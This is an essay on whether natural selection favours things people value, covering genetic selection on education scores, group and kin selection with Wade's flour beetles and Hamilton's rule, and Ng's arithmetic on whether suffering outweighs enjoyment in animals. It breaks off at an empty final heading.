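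A meta-analysis cited by Kong and colleagues found that measured IQ instead rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points per decade. Many researchers attribute this rise, known as the Flynn effect, to changes in schooling, technology and living conditions. The rise is ten times as large as even the extrapolated genetic decline. Kong and colleagues could not measure the Flynn effect in their own data, but if Iceland had a similar one, it would have hidden the decline completely. As in the patience example with better schools, children outscored their parents for reasons that had nothing to do with who had more children.

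### The United States and elsewhere

A year before the Icelandic results, Beauchamp had found selection in the same direction in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*. He used a national survey of older Americans, with 3,416 women and 2,571 men of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He divided each person's number of children by the average for people of the same sex born at about the same time, then compared the result with their polygenic scores. For both sexes, the decline in the education score was equivalent to 0.022 years of schooling per generation, or about a week. The uncertainty was considerable, with a range of 0.009 to 0.036 years for women. For the whole genetic component, including the part that the score misses, he estimated a decline of about a month and a half per generation.

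Survival was a problem in this study too. Among women born from 1924 to 1930, those with more schooling had fewer children, but among those who lived long enough to give DNA, women with more schooling had more children. Beauchamp left this older group out of his main analysis and reports that including it does not change his main results.

In *When genes and environment disagree*, a commentary on his paper, Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016) wrote that scientists could now observe ongoing selection in humans at the molecular level for the first time. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024) extended the analysis with the same survey and found that scores associated with more education were selected against in all three generations. Because the data overlap, this is weaker confirmation than data from a new country would provide.

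An economic explanation is that people who could earn more lose more earnings by having children. The theory predicts stronger selection among parents who are poor, less educated, unmarried or young. The 2024 study found this among poor and unmarried parents but not among less educated or young ones, so the theory is at best incomplete.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* uses a much larger sample of 409,629 people in Britain and covers 33 polygenic scores. Several average scores changed by around 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. Emigration or differences in who volunteered could have caused some of that change, so the researchers also compared people's scores with how many children they had. That comparison still doesn't control for many other things that affect fertility.

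*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that education had opposite relationships with fertility in men and women, and cites similar findings from the Nordic countries. It also mentions a Wisconsin study in which a genetic tendency towards education reduced the number of children only in men, whereas in Iceland the effect was stronger in women. These differences would be expected if the covariance between education and fertility depends on local customs about work, marriage and when to start a family.

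### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Studies of modern people cover a few generations at most. Akbari and colleagues looked much further back, using DNA from people who lived over a span of 18,000 years and from 6,438 modern people for comparison. A variant can become common through migration or chance as well as selection. To separate selection from these other causes, they tested whether the date when a person lived helped predict their variants, after accounting for how closely that person was related to everyone else in the sample.

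They found 479 places in the genome where they were at least 99% confident of selection in a consistent direction. But they estimate that such selection caused only about 2% of the change in variant frequencies.

They also calculated polygenic scores for the ancient people. Over ten thousand years, these were some of the changes in the average:

| Score for | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
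| Household income | +1.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 |
| Smoking | −0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |

Most people would approve of most of this list. It is probably the best genetic evidence from recent human history for the track-record claim, although the same study also found selection for variants that raise the risk of coeliac disease, gout and Crohn's disease.

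Europe had no tobacco until about 500 years ago, and no household income in the modern sense for most of the period, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants affected. Akbari and colleagues point out that the variants behind the rising scores for schooling, income and intelligence overlap heavily with those behind the falling scores for body fat and other diabetes risks. Perhaps farming made it less useful to store fat, and the education score rose as a side effect. Or the fall in the body fat score may have been the side effect. Akbari's team tried to narrow this down by separating the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest, but both parts had risen and the difference between them was not significant.

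### Has the direction changed?

Selection on the education score has apparently reversed. The score rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend was close to zero, and the twentieth-century studies found a decline. Akbari and colleagues cite Iceland as a case of selection opposite to the long-term trend. Nine years earlier, Kong and colleagues had reasoned that the variants that raise the score must have been advantageous at some point, or they would not have become common.

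The recent decline is also much faster than the earlier rise. A rise of 0.63 standard deviations over ten thousand years averages 0.0006 per decade, about a sixteenth of the Icelandic rate. If the Icelandic rate continued, it would undo the whole rise in a little over 600 years. The comparison is rough because the two studies built their scores from different data. Nobody has good grounds for projecting a twentieth-century birth pattern over six centuries, either. Very early births account for so much of the Icelandic effect that it might shrink as they become rarer, and Kong and colleagues mention that the decline may be temporary.

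The date of the change is unknown because the Icelandic data begin with people born in 1910. But reversals are not unusual. A variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to 9% between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%, perhaps because different diseases had become common.

### A score is not a valued trait

A polygenic score is a crude measure even of education. The Icelandic score explained 3.74% of the differences in schooling between people, so it predicts any individual's schooling very poorly. It also captures some effects that don't come directly from a person's own genes. Parents with high scores may provide a home that helps their children, whether or not the children inherit the variants. When Akbari and colleagues used family studies to isolate the direct effects, they still found signs of selection for the schooling score, but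 much weaker ones.

Differences between populations can also produce trends unrelated to selection. Without a correction for ancestry, the ancient DNA appeared to show overwhelming evidence of a change in the score for height, but this evidence disappeared once the correction was made. The schooling result held when researchers recalculated the score with data from East Asia, where the pattern of ancestry is unrelated to that of ancient Europe. But a score that works within one population may mislead when researchers compare several. *The Bell Curve Revisited*, which used DNA to test claims from a well-known book on intelligence and class, left out the book's claims about race because polygenic scores do not permit unbiased comparisons between people of different continental ancestries.

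Few people would, on reflection, want more years of schooling regardless of what anyone learned. They want understanding, the chance of a better job, or the pleasure of reading, and a person can have all of these with a low score. Nobody has tracked how fitness varied with curiosity or good judgement over ten thousand years. Doing so would be hard, because skeletons preserve DNA but not how people thought or behaved.

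## Does selection favour restraint and kindness?

Biologists have made predictions about how selection affects restraint and helpfulness, and one famous prediction failed. In the mid-twentieth century, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and others believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid overpopulating their habitat and using up their prey. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts what happened to the idea in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences.

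### Why restrained breeders lose

Yudkowsky uses foxes that eat rabbits to illustrate the problem. Suppose one fox in a hundred in a valley raises four cubs, the rest raise two, and cubs take after their parents.

1. In the next generation, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained foxes doubles, from 1:99 to 2:99.
2. As foxes multiply, rabbits become scarce and cubs starve. But any cub in the valley can eat a rabbit that a restrained fox has left alone, so cubs of both types starve at the same rate.
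3. The ratio therefore keeps doubling. After seven generations it is 128:99, and after ten generations 91% of the foxes are unrestrained.

The famine harms every fox, but it doesn't reverse the trend because it harms the unrestrained ones no more than the others. A fox that could foresee the famine might have reasons to hold back, but a future famine can't affect which foxes leave more offspring now.

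Some animals do have fewer young than they could, because more of their offspring survive in total that way. A bird that lays eight small eggs, of which 20% survive, raises 1.6 young on average. If it lays four large ones and 60% survive, it raises 2.4. Selection therefore favours the smaller clutch, whether or not it conserves the island's food.

Defenders of restraint replied that foxes might live in many valleys with little movement between them. Where foxes bred freely they would starve, and foxes from restrained valleys could then move in. This is group selection, in which some groups die out and others found new groups. It can work in principle, but a single unrestrained immigrant is enough to start the doubling in a restrained valley. Yudkowsky gives the condition for restraint to spread as:

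C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>

C is how much a fox loses by showing restraint, and B is how much its neighbours gain. F<sub>ST</sub> measures how closely related neighbours are on average, compared with the population as a whole.

In a simulation he cites, altruists gave up 3% of their fitness, and groups made up only of altruists were twice as fit as groups with none. Each group had 25 members, and newcomers from other groups replaced 20% of the members who died. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish individuals coexisted. But selfish individuals took over completely if groups had 50 members or if altruists gave up 6% of their fitness. When altruists gave up more than 10%, groups had to be as small as about five members for altruism to survive. Foxes that give up half their cubs sacrifice far more than 10% of their fitness.

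According to Yudkowsky, observation did more than mathematics to settle the argument. Predators turned out not to restrain their breeding, and their populations often crash along with those of their prey. He admits he has forgotten which species the dispute was about, so his essay is weak evidence on this point, but the reasoning about the valley doesn't depend on it.

### Wade's flour beetles

Conditions that are rare in nature can be easy to create in a laboratory. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) kept many separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Every 37 days he selected whole populations, favouring those with the most adults in one treatment and those with the fewest in another. In the control populations, selection acted only on individuals within each population.

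The treatment for low numbers favoured groups that stayed small, as Wynne-Edwards had hoped nature would. According to Yudkowsky, the adult beetles evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of laying fewer eggs. Wade lists cannibalism as one of four traits that changed, so it was probably not the whole response.

Selection could act on cannibalism because beetles inherit different tendencies towards it. Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001), in *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, studied a related species, the confused flour beetle. Inbred strains with high and low rates of cannibalism had stayed different for more than two decades, although nobody was selecting to keep them so. The researchers also note that cannibalism can greatly affect population size.

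When an experimenter selects for small populations, cannibalism evolves much more easily than laying fewer eggs. Selection within the population can also favour cannibalism, because a beetle that eats another's eggs gets a meal and removes competitors of its own young. A beetle that lays fewer eggs loses out to its neighbours.

The control populations fell from more than 200 adults to about 50, although no one was selecting for low numbers. Competition between individuals had made the groups far less productive.

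Selecting individuals for a trait can even reduce that trait in their descendants. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000), a review of work on plants, insects and birds, reports that plants selected for large leaf area had descendants with smaller leaves, and that beetles selected for leaving their population had descendants that left less often. These traits depended on interactions between individuals. For example, a plant may have the largest leaves in its plot because it stunts its neighbours. If its offspring filled a plot, they would stunt each other. Poultry breeders have had a similar problem with hens.

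### Looking for solutions one would like

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, asked why the biologists had not thought of cannibalism. He imagined a tribe that expects food to run short. Someone might propose that each couple have only one child, but nobody would propose that couples have as many children as possible and then hunt down and eat other couples' children, especially the girls. People search so efficiently for solutions they prefer that terrible options never come to mind.

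Natural selection doesn't favour outcomes because humans prefer them, so the most likely result can be one that no decent person would consider. Yudkowsky thinks the group selectionists started with the idea that nature is harmonious, looked for a mechanism that would make it so, and didn't ask what else group selection might produce once they had found it.

This is partly a guess about the scientists' private reasoning, and Yudkowsky offers no letters or notebooks to support it. They might just have misjudged how strong group selection was. His advice is useful either way. He suggests that anyone who predicts selection will produce a pleasant solution to a problem should first list the unpleasant ones and check whether any of them would spread more easily.

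A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that he was too optimistic about people, since human groups short of resources have often done terrible things, such as enslaving their neighbours and preventing them from having children. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't claimed no human would think of such things, only that his readers wouldn't and the group selectionists hadn't. The lesson is therefore more about the habits of comfortable people than about human nature in general.

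A pessimist who finds nature cruel may be too quick to predict that selection will eliminate all kindness, which is also wrong.

### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton published a condition for a helpful trait to spread even though it costs the helper offspring. Hamilton's rule is:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the helper's variants. It matters because helping an average member have more offspring would increase the helping variant and its rivals in the same proportion, leaving their shares unchanged.

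For ordinary sexual species without inbreeding, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Recipient | Relatedness | Extra offspring needed for each one given up |
|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| Half-sibling | 1/4 | More than 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | More than 8 |
| Unrelated member of the population | 0 | No number is enough |

If an animal gives up one offspring to help its sister raise three more, then r × b is 1.5 and the helping variant spreads. If it does the same for a cousin, r × b is 0.375 and the variant declines. Relatedness can also restrain harm. Indian meal moths evolve lower rates of cannibalism when their larvae disperse less, because the larvae that a cannibal would eat are then more often its relatives.

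In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, an essay for the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) lists ways in which people favour relatives over others. People are more likely to feed relatives, live near them, take risks to protect them, give them organs and leave them money. The love behind this is real, and genes for it became common because they led people to help relatives. Pinker warns against concluding that the love comes from an unconscious wish to spread one's genes.

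People recognise relatives by cues, such as growing up together, that can be misleading. Pinker thinks this is why people can love adopted children and why armies and religious orders call their members brothers. The evolutionary error behind an adoptive parent's love does not make that love less valuable. But within a family, Hamilton's rule predicts limits that many people would not endorse, since a sibling counts for half as much as oneself and a cousin for an eighth. The feelings that lead people to care for a sick brother also lead officials to give jobs to their nephews.

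### Returning favours

Natural selection can favour helping an unrelated individual if it leads to help in return. Robert Trivers set out this theory, called reciprocal altruism, in 1971. If a favour lowers the giver's fitness by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 3, and the recipient later returns a favour of the same size, both end up 2 units better off. The giver gains on average as long as the chance of a return is more than one in three.

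The recipient may take the favour and give nothing back. Pinker argues that several moral emotions reduce this risk. Gratitude leads people to repay those who helped them, and anger makes them stop helping those who exploited them. People also feel contrition towards someone they have cheated if they will need that person's cooperation.

These emotions do not require anyone to calculate. They can also make people kind to strangers they will never meet again, because it is hard to tell in advance which strangers they will meet again. Suppose a helper gives up 1 unit each time and a lasting friendship is worth 20. If one encounter in ten leads to friendship, always helping returns an average of 2 units for each unit given up. Someone who helps only when sure of a return gives up slightly less but misses the friendships. Pinker concludes that the theory does not imply that generosity is a sham.

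Reciprocity does not favour helping people when it is obvious from the start that they can never repay. A person with a terminal illness may have nothing to offer, and people not yet born cannot return a favour. People do care about both, perhaps because feelings that evolved for other purposes extend to them, but the theory of reciprocity doesn't predict that this care will persist if it reduces the helper's reproductive success.

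### Reputation and the choice of partners

Language lets people learn how someone treats others without being cheated first. A generous person may then receive help from people who have only heard of them. People can also choose whom to work with, trade with or marry, so someone known to be fair will have more and better offers. This process, known as partner choice, can reward kindness even when the recipient never repays it.

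In a laboratory public goods game, players receive money and decide how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. Suppose four players receive £10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with £20. But each pound contributed returns only 50p to the contributor, so a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends up with £25. Pinker reports that when people play such games repeatedly, contributions typically dwindle to nothing.

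Players in public-goods games contribute more when they can fine free-riders or when their reputations are at stake, and they choose partners who seem less likely to free-ride. Some pay to punish free-riders even when the game is anonymous and they have been told they won't meet the others again. Defenders of group selection have treated this as evidence of real self-sacrifice for the group. Pinker answers that people's intuitions developed in a world where no one could guarantee anonymity, and that they may persist despite an experimenter's assurances. His explanation is plausible, but it would also fit almost any amount of generosity in such games, so these results alone aren't enough to show which view is right.

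The benefits of a good reputation go to people who are thought kind. Pinker points out that people have an incentive to exaggerate their generosity, and others have an incentive to see through the exaggeration. One credible way to look like an altruist is to be one, so reputation can encourage real kindness. But the incentive weakens when nobody will find out or when the people who judge reputations approve of cruelty. Partner choice can also disadvantage people with little to offer, such as those who are ill or poor, because others gain little from being their partners.

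### Why incoming males kill infants

When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs that earlier males fathered. Males do the same in some populations of langurs, a group of Asian monkeys. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, who studied langurs at Mount Abu in India in the 1970s, argued that the killing is a reproductive strategy. A nursing female usually doesn't conceive, and she becomes fertile sooner if her infant dies.

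A newcomer's time is limited, because other males will eventually drive him out. If he can expect to hold the group for 24 months and a nursing mother will not conceive for another 12, sparing her infant halves the time he has to father offspring with her. In Hamilton's terms, the benefit to the infant is enormous but its relatedness to him is close to zero, so r × b is too. An infant can't return the favour, and females have little chance to choose a gentler male once he has driven out his rivals. A variant that made males spare such infants would leave fewer copies than one that made males kill them.

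Hrdy's critics suggested that overcrowding or accidents during fights caused the killings. In 1999 Carola Borries and colleagues published DNA tests of langurs in Nepal that supported Hrdy. The males had not fathered the infants they attacked, and the presumed killers had probably fathered the mothers' next infants.

A male that kills another male's young may defend his own, so selection has not made him simply cruel. His behaviour towards infants depends on whose they are. Almost anyone watching would want him to treat all infants as he treats his own, and the group would raise more young if he did, but neither fact gives a more merciful variant an advantage over its rivals.

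### The case for selection between groups

Group selection still has defenders, such as the biologist David Sloan Wilson. The biologist E. O. Wilson also came to support it late in his career. Its modern defenders argue for multilevel selection, the theory that selection acts within groups and between them at the same time. Selfish individuals do better than altruists within a group, but groups of altruists do better than selfish groups, so altruism spreads when the second effect is larger. These defenders do not argue that animals generally act for the good of their species.

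Altruists can become a smaller share of every group and still become a larger share of the whole population, as a numerical example shows. Two groups have 100 members each. Every individual leaves one offspring, plus its share of any extra offspring provided by altruists in its group. Each altruist gives up half an offspring and provides five extra ones, spread evenly over the whole group including itself.

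| Group | Helpers before | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Helpers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 of 100 (80%) | 4.5 | 5 | 360 of 460 (78%) |
| Second | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1.5 | 2 | 30 of 190 (16%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | | | 390 of 650 (60%) |

The share of helpers falls in both groups but rises from 50% to 60% overall, because the group with more helpers grows much faster. In the Price equation, the difference in growth between the groups adds about 12.5 percentage points to the helpers' share, and competition inside the groups removes about 2.5.

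The gain lasts only if groups continue to differ. If all the offspring mix and form new groups with 60% helpers in each, their share falls to 57% in the next generation. If the two groups never mix, the share of helpers keeps falling in both until hardly any are left. Helpers need some process that repeatedly brings them together, such as small numbers of relatives founding new groups.

Defenders can also point to experiments. Yudkowsky treats Wade's flour beetles as a warning against wishful thinking, but they also responded to selection between groups, which sceptics had doubted would be effective. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*, David Sloan Wilson recounts a review by Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, who concluded that group selection had been effective in every laboratory experiment on it. *Experimental studies of group selection* covers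 natural as well as manipulated populations and reports that group selection was often as strong as individual selection.

This is good evidence that groups can respond to selection, and that theorists had underestimated how strongly. It is weaker evidence about how often selection among groups in nature rewards kindness. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the trait that determines which groups reproduce, and Wade's low-number treatment shows that this trait need not be kindness.

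### Pinker's objections

Pinker's first complaint is that people use "group selection" for too many things. If each deer in a herd runs fast to save itself, the herd is fast, but selection has acted on individual deer. Similarly, a man who fights off raiders may save his village along with himself and his children, and individual selection can explain his courage.

Pinker also denies that the success of nations and religions is natural selection in the strict sense. The Roman Empire became powerful by growing, not by producing many smaller empires that resembled it. Its leaders also designed their tactics, whereas mutations aren't directed at a goal. The point about copying is stronger, since Godfrey-Smith allows that selection can work on directed variation. Pinker's argument is compatible with cultures competing and the winners' customs spreading. He thinks historians can explain this without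 borrowing a theory from biology.

His main objection concerns self-sacrifice. If competition between groups had shaped human nature as it may have shaped bees, he argues, people should sacrifice themselves for their group spontaneously and without reward. If selection instead favoured people who helped themselves and their families, such sacrifices should depend on pressure or deception. He thinks history supports the second prediction. In tribal warfare, men prefer low-risk ambushes, and among the Turkana of East Africa they tend to hang back unless others shame or beat them for cowardice. Early states relied on slaves, and later ones on conscripts. Volunteers in the First World War mostly expected a quick victory, and when that hope faded, armies used the threat of execution to keep men fighting.

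This is a strong argument against the idea that people are like soldier ants. It is weaker against multilevel selection as the Wilsons describe it, because they expect selfishness to survive too. A species shaped by both individual and group selection might well include reluctant soldiers who sometimes throw themselves on grenades. Pinker attributes such sacrifices to loyalty to a few comrades who have become like family, and quotes a former Marine who wrote that men fight for one another and not for a flag. The two sides disagree partly because neither has said how much sacrifice its theory predicts.

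Biologists disagree even about why selection favours worker bees that die stinging intruders. Such a worker has no offspring to lose, and she protects a queen who is usually her mother and will produce the next colonies. E. O. Wilson explains her sacrifice by selection between colonies, but most biologists explain it by relatedness.

### What both sides accept

In many cases the two theories are different ways of doing the same calculation. In the example of the two groups, members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble the whole population, and F<sub>ST</sub>, which serves as relatedness, is 0.36. With b = 5 and c = 0.5, Hamilton's rule gives 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 > 0.5, so helping should spread. It also predicts the same rise from 50% to 60%. Every number in the table is the same whether the example is described in terms of groups or relatedness.

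Both sides accept that humans evolved to live in groups and that this produced real moral feelings. They also agree that a trait that leaves its bearers with fewer offspring will disappear if its benefits go equally to everyone, as in the valley of the foxes. Their remaining disagreement is largely about history, such as whether early human groups differed enough, and replaced each other often enough, for competition between them to matter.

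If competition between groups did matter, it would favour sacrifice for one's own group rather than kindness in general. Pinker notes that if virtue meant this kind of sacrifice, fascism would be the ultimate virtuous ideology. A person can also be good by helping individuals, including foreigners and animals, whether or not this makes any group stronger. Competition between groups does not favour that kind of goodness, and it works against anyone who is kind to the enemy.

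## Does selection favour happy lives?

Selection can act on a feeling only through the feeling's effect on how many offspring an animal leaves. Fear that keeps a mouse away from cats helps the mouse leave more offspring, even if it is anxious all its life. An animal can therefore be well adapted and have a bad life.

Six months after publishing *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin wrote to the American botanist Asa Gray that there seemed to be "too much misery in the world" for him to see design and kindness everywhere. He could not believe that a good and all-powerful God had deliberately designed cats to play with mice, or created the Ichneumonidae, wasps whose larvae feed inside living caterpillars. But he was also unwilling to attribute the whole universe, and especially human nature, to "brute force". He leaned towards the idea that the laws were designed and the details left to chance,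 though this didn't satisfy him.

Selection can explain why some wasps have larvae that feed on living caterpillars. Wasps whose larvae eat well leave more descendants, and the caterpillar's pain, if it feels any, makes no difference to that unless it helps the caterpillar fight back.

John Stuart Mill's essay *Nature* (1874) argues that nearly everything people are hanged or imprisoned for doing to one another is among "nature's every day performances". Nature burns, starves, freezes and poisons people, whether they are good or bad. Some of his contemporaries replied that all this served wise ends. Mill answered that nobody consistently believed it, or they would think it impious to drain a marsh, cure a toothache or put up an umbrella. He thought people should try to improve on nature rather than imitate it.

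In this letter and this essay, Darwin and Mill gave reasons to think that nature doesn't act by human standards, but they didn't weigh the suffering against the enjoyment, such as that of a cat sleeping in the sun after tormenting a mouse. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science that would do this. He defined an animal's welfare as its total enjoyment minus its total suffering, counting both how intense each feeling is and how long it lasts.

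### Feelings as rewards and penalties

Animals can do many useful things without feeling anything. A person who touches a flame pulls their hand away before it hurts, because the spinal cord triggers the movement before the signal reaches the brain. The pain that follows teaches the person to avoid flames.

Ng argued that inborn responses work well in simple surroundings, but that complex ones present too many combinations for genes to specify the best response to each. Animals that can choose do better there, as long as something steers their choices towards survival and reproduction. Pleasure and pain do this, because eating when hungry feels good and injuries hurt.

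The human brain is 2–3% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and some of that energy presumably goes to conscious experience. If an animal could make equally good choices with less energy by feeling nothing, selection would favour that. This is one reason some people worry about joyless workers in the far future.

A choice depends on the difference between how the options feel. Suppose that, for an animal, eating feels like +5 and going hungry feels like −5. If both feelings were 10 points better, eating would be +15 and hunger +5, and the animal would have just as strong a reason to look for food. A species could in principle live in constant delight, guided by small changes in how delighted it felt. The happier and unhappier versions would make the same choices, so selection would not favour either on that basis.

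### Why happiness fades

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker ask what kind of happiness would guide choices best. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument for ranking actions. Their argument depends on the capacity for happiness being limited, as Collins explains in *The evolution of happiness*.

To see why the limit matters, suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she can't notice differences smaller than 1. Over her lifetime, a day's search might bring in from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit. If her happiness scale covered that whole range, each point would stand for 100 pieces. A patch of trees that yields 160 would then feel the same as one that yields 140, and she would often choose the worse one.

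She would do better if the scale covered only the results she could expect at the moment. In a season when patches yield between 100 and 200 pieces, each point would stand for 10 pieces, and the better patch would feel 2 points better. But if a richer season brought yields of 600 to 700, every patch would feel like a 10 until the scale moved up. Once it had moved, 650 pieces would feel the same as 150 did before, so she would be no happier with more than four times as much fruit.

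The same reasoning explains why people compare themselves with their neighbours. If the forager brings home 150 pieces while everyone around her brings home 190, conditions are evidently good and she has chosen badly. She can judge what was possible from other people's results, so a useful scale takes them into account. Rayo and Becker compare this with designing incentives for workers. A manager learns more about a salesman's effort by comparing his sales with those of others in the same market than by looking at his sales alone.

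In Rayo and Becker's model, happiness therefore rises and falls with events but keeps returning to its long-term average. People seem to work this way to some extent. The wellbeing paper *Hedonic Capital* describes how they recover from disability and other misfortunes, and how lottery winners gain little lasting happiness. But this isn't an independent test of the model, because Rayo and Becker built it to explain such patterns. An earlier version, *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, presents it as a unified account of known facts about happiness.

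If the model is right, success at what selection favours doesn't bring lasting happiness, and failure needn't bring lasting misery. But the model doesn't show whether the average feeling is pleasant, because adding 10 points to every feeling would leave the forager's choices unchanged, as it did for the hungry animal.

### Ng's argument that suffering predominates

Ng thought that the resources needed to produce feelings would determine the average. He asked why starving animals suffer instead of merely enjoying themselves less than well-fed ones, and answered that the alternative would be wasteful. He assumed that each extra unit of pleasure or pain takes more resources than the last, and that pain takes about as many as pleasure.

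Suppose the cost of a feeling is the square of its intensity, and a species needs a gap of 10 between how success and failure feel. If there is one failure for each success, these are some of the ways to produce the gap:

| Success feels like | Failure feels like | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| +15 | +5 | 225 + 25 = 250 |
| +10 | 0 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| +5 | −5 | 25 + 25 = 50 |

The last option uses the fewest resources, so selection would favour making failure painful. On these assumptions, enjoyment and suffering would be equal if half of all animals succeeded.

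In most species far more than half fail. Ng wrote n for the number of failures per success, E for the enjoyment of an animal that succeeds, and S for the suffering of one that fails. C<sub>E</sub> and C<sub>S</sub> are the costs of producing these feelings. He took selection to maximise the gap, E + S, for a fixed total cost of C<sub>E</sub> + n × C<sub>S</sub>. The best design then satisfies:

n × E′ = S′

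Here E′ and S′ are the extra enjoyment and suffering that one more unit of cost would produce. Spending one more unit on suffering for every failure costs n times as much as spending one more on enjoyment for the single success, so it is worthwhile only if it adds n times as much to the gap. Because returns diminish, this happens only when C<sub>S</sub> is smaller than C<sub>E</sub>. In species with many failures, each failure should therefore bring less suffering than each success brings enjoyment. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species.

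An animal that tries harder raises its chance of moving from failure to success, and it gains E + S from that move. Ng used this to answer the objection that an intelligent animal would ignore large rewards it was unlikely to get.

He then argued that the fairness doesn't go far enough. For each animal enjoying itself, n animals suffer, and he thought a graph showed that their total suffering, n × S, must exceed its enjoyment, E. He called this the Buddhist premise, after the teaching that suffering predominates in life. He described it as controversial and said its assumptions needed more scrutiny.

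### What the correction changed

Twenty-four years later, Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, kept the condition n × E′ = S′ but showed that the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Whether total suffering exceeds total enjoyment depends on how quickly returns diminish.

The table below shows three possibilities for a species with eight failures per success. In each row, the intensity of a feeling is its cost C raised to some power. One unit of suffering is defined as the amount each failure involves.

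| Intensity of feeling | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the eight failures | Which is greater? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C<sup>1/4</sup> | 2 | 8 | Suffering |
| C<sup>1/2</sup> | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| C<sup>3/4</sup> | 512 | 8 | Enjoyment |

All three rows satisfy Ng's original assumptions, since returns diminish in each. The middle row repeats the earlier example in which cost was the square of intensity. Groff and Ng's counterexample is the last row, where E = n³ × S.

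They also found the condition that would rescue the original conclusion. Since n = S′/E′, the claim that n × S > E is the same as:

S × S′ > E × E′

Each side is half the slope of the square of the function that turns cost into feeling. C<sub>S</sub> is smaller than C<sub>E</sub>, so the left side is greater if that slope falls as cost rises. This means that the square of the function must show diminishing returns, not just the function itself. It does in the first row of the table, where the square is C<sup>1/2</sup>, but not in the last, where it is C<sup>3/2</sup>.

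Biologists don't know which is closer to the truth. Groff and Ng suggest that feelings may follow a logarithmic curve, because perception often does. People can tell a 10 cm line from an 11 cm line, but they need a line of about 110 cm to see that it is longer than a 100 cm one. Reported life satisfaction also rises roughly with the logarithm of income. These are loose analogies, since neither measures the resources a body uses to produce pain, and Groff and Ng call the evidence suggestive at most.

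Even with a logarithmic curve, whether enjoyment outweighs suffering can depend on the species' resource budget. Suppose intensity is ln(C + 1) and there are nine failures per success. With an average budget of 1 unit per animal, the best design gives the successful animal 2.30 units of enjoyment and the nine failures a total of 0.95 units of suffering. With 3 units per animal, enjoyment rises to 3.00, but total suffering rises to 7.19. If a bigger budget means more intense experience, animals with richer feelings would tend to have worse lives. But Groff and Ng aren't sure how to interpret the budget, and a larger brain might need more resources to produce the same feeling.

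The corrected model still makes large assumptions, including that an animal either succeeds or fails completely and that feelings exist to reward and punish. If emotions mainly help animals concentrate on threats and opportunities, how often these arise matters more than the number of failures. Feelings might also hinder an animal by distracting it rather than by using energy, and pleasure and pain may not be equally distracting.

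Groff and Ng believe that nature matches one of the model's predictions, because when animals have huge numbers of young, most of the young die very early and so have little time to suffer. This is weak support, since a short life also leaves less time for enjoyment and doesn't show that the pain of dying is any milder.

### The arithmetic of early death

A simpler argument for pessimism doesn't depend on the cost of feelings, and the correction leaves it standing. In a stable population, about two offspring per pair survive to breed, as with the oysters that Darwin's theory has to account for. The rest die young or never manage to reproduce. Ng reprinted figures for how many young various animals have in a season, from which one can work out how many must fail:

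| Animal | Young or eggs per season | Share that never breed, if the parents have only one season |
|---|---|---|
| Starling | 4–6 | 50–67% |
| Dog | 7 on average | 71% |
| Housefly | 75–200 | 97–99% |
| American lobster | 8,500 | 99.98% |
| Bullfrog | 6,000–20,000 | 99.97–99.99% |

Parents that breed for several seasons have more young in total, so an even larger share of those young must die without reproducing. Almost all bullfrogs die as eggs, tadpoles or very young frogs, so the typical bullfrog never becomes an adult.

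How much this matters for welfare depends on what dying is like and how long it takes. Suppose a pair of bullfrogs lays 10,000 eggs, and each of the 9,998 young that die suffers for one minute. That adds up to about seven days of suffering, which the two survivors could offset with three and a half days each of equally intense enjoyment. But if each of the young that die starves for a day, the total is 27 years. Each survivor would then need nearly 14 years of uninterrupted enjoyment, longer than most bullfrogs live.

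Ng gave another example in which selection can favour the worse outcome. Each of the young that survives to breed has a welfare of +2, and each that dies has −1. If a parent has ten young and three survive, their total welfare is 6 − 7 = −1. If a parent has five young and two survive, the total is 4 − 3 = +1. Selection favours the first parent because more of its young survive. The welfare scores are invented, but changing them would not change which parent selection favours.

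The extra deaths may not produce a larger population in the long run. In a standard model of competing species, Ng found that the eventual number of animals depends on resources, not birth rates. A species in which every parent had fewer young could therefore be just as numerous and suffer less. But parents that had more surviving young would displace the others, for the same reason that restrained foxes lose out to unrestrained ones.

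### Can the young feel anything?

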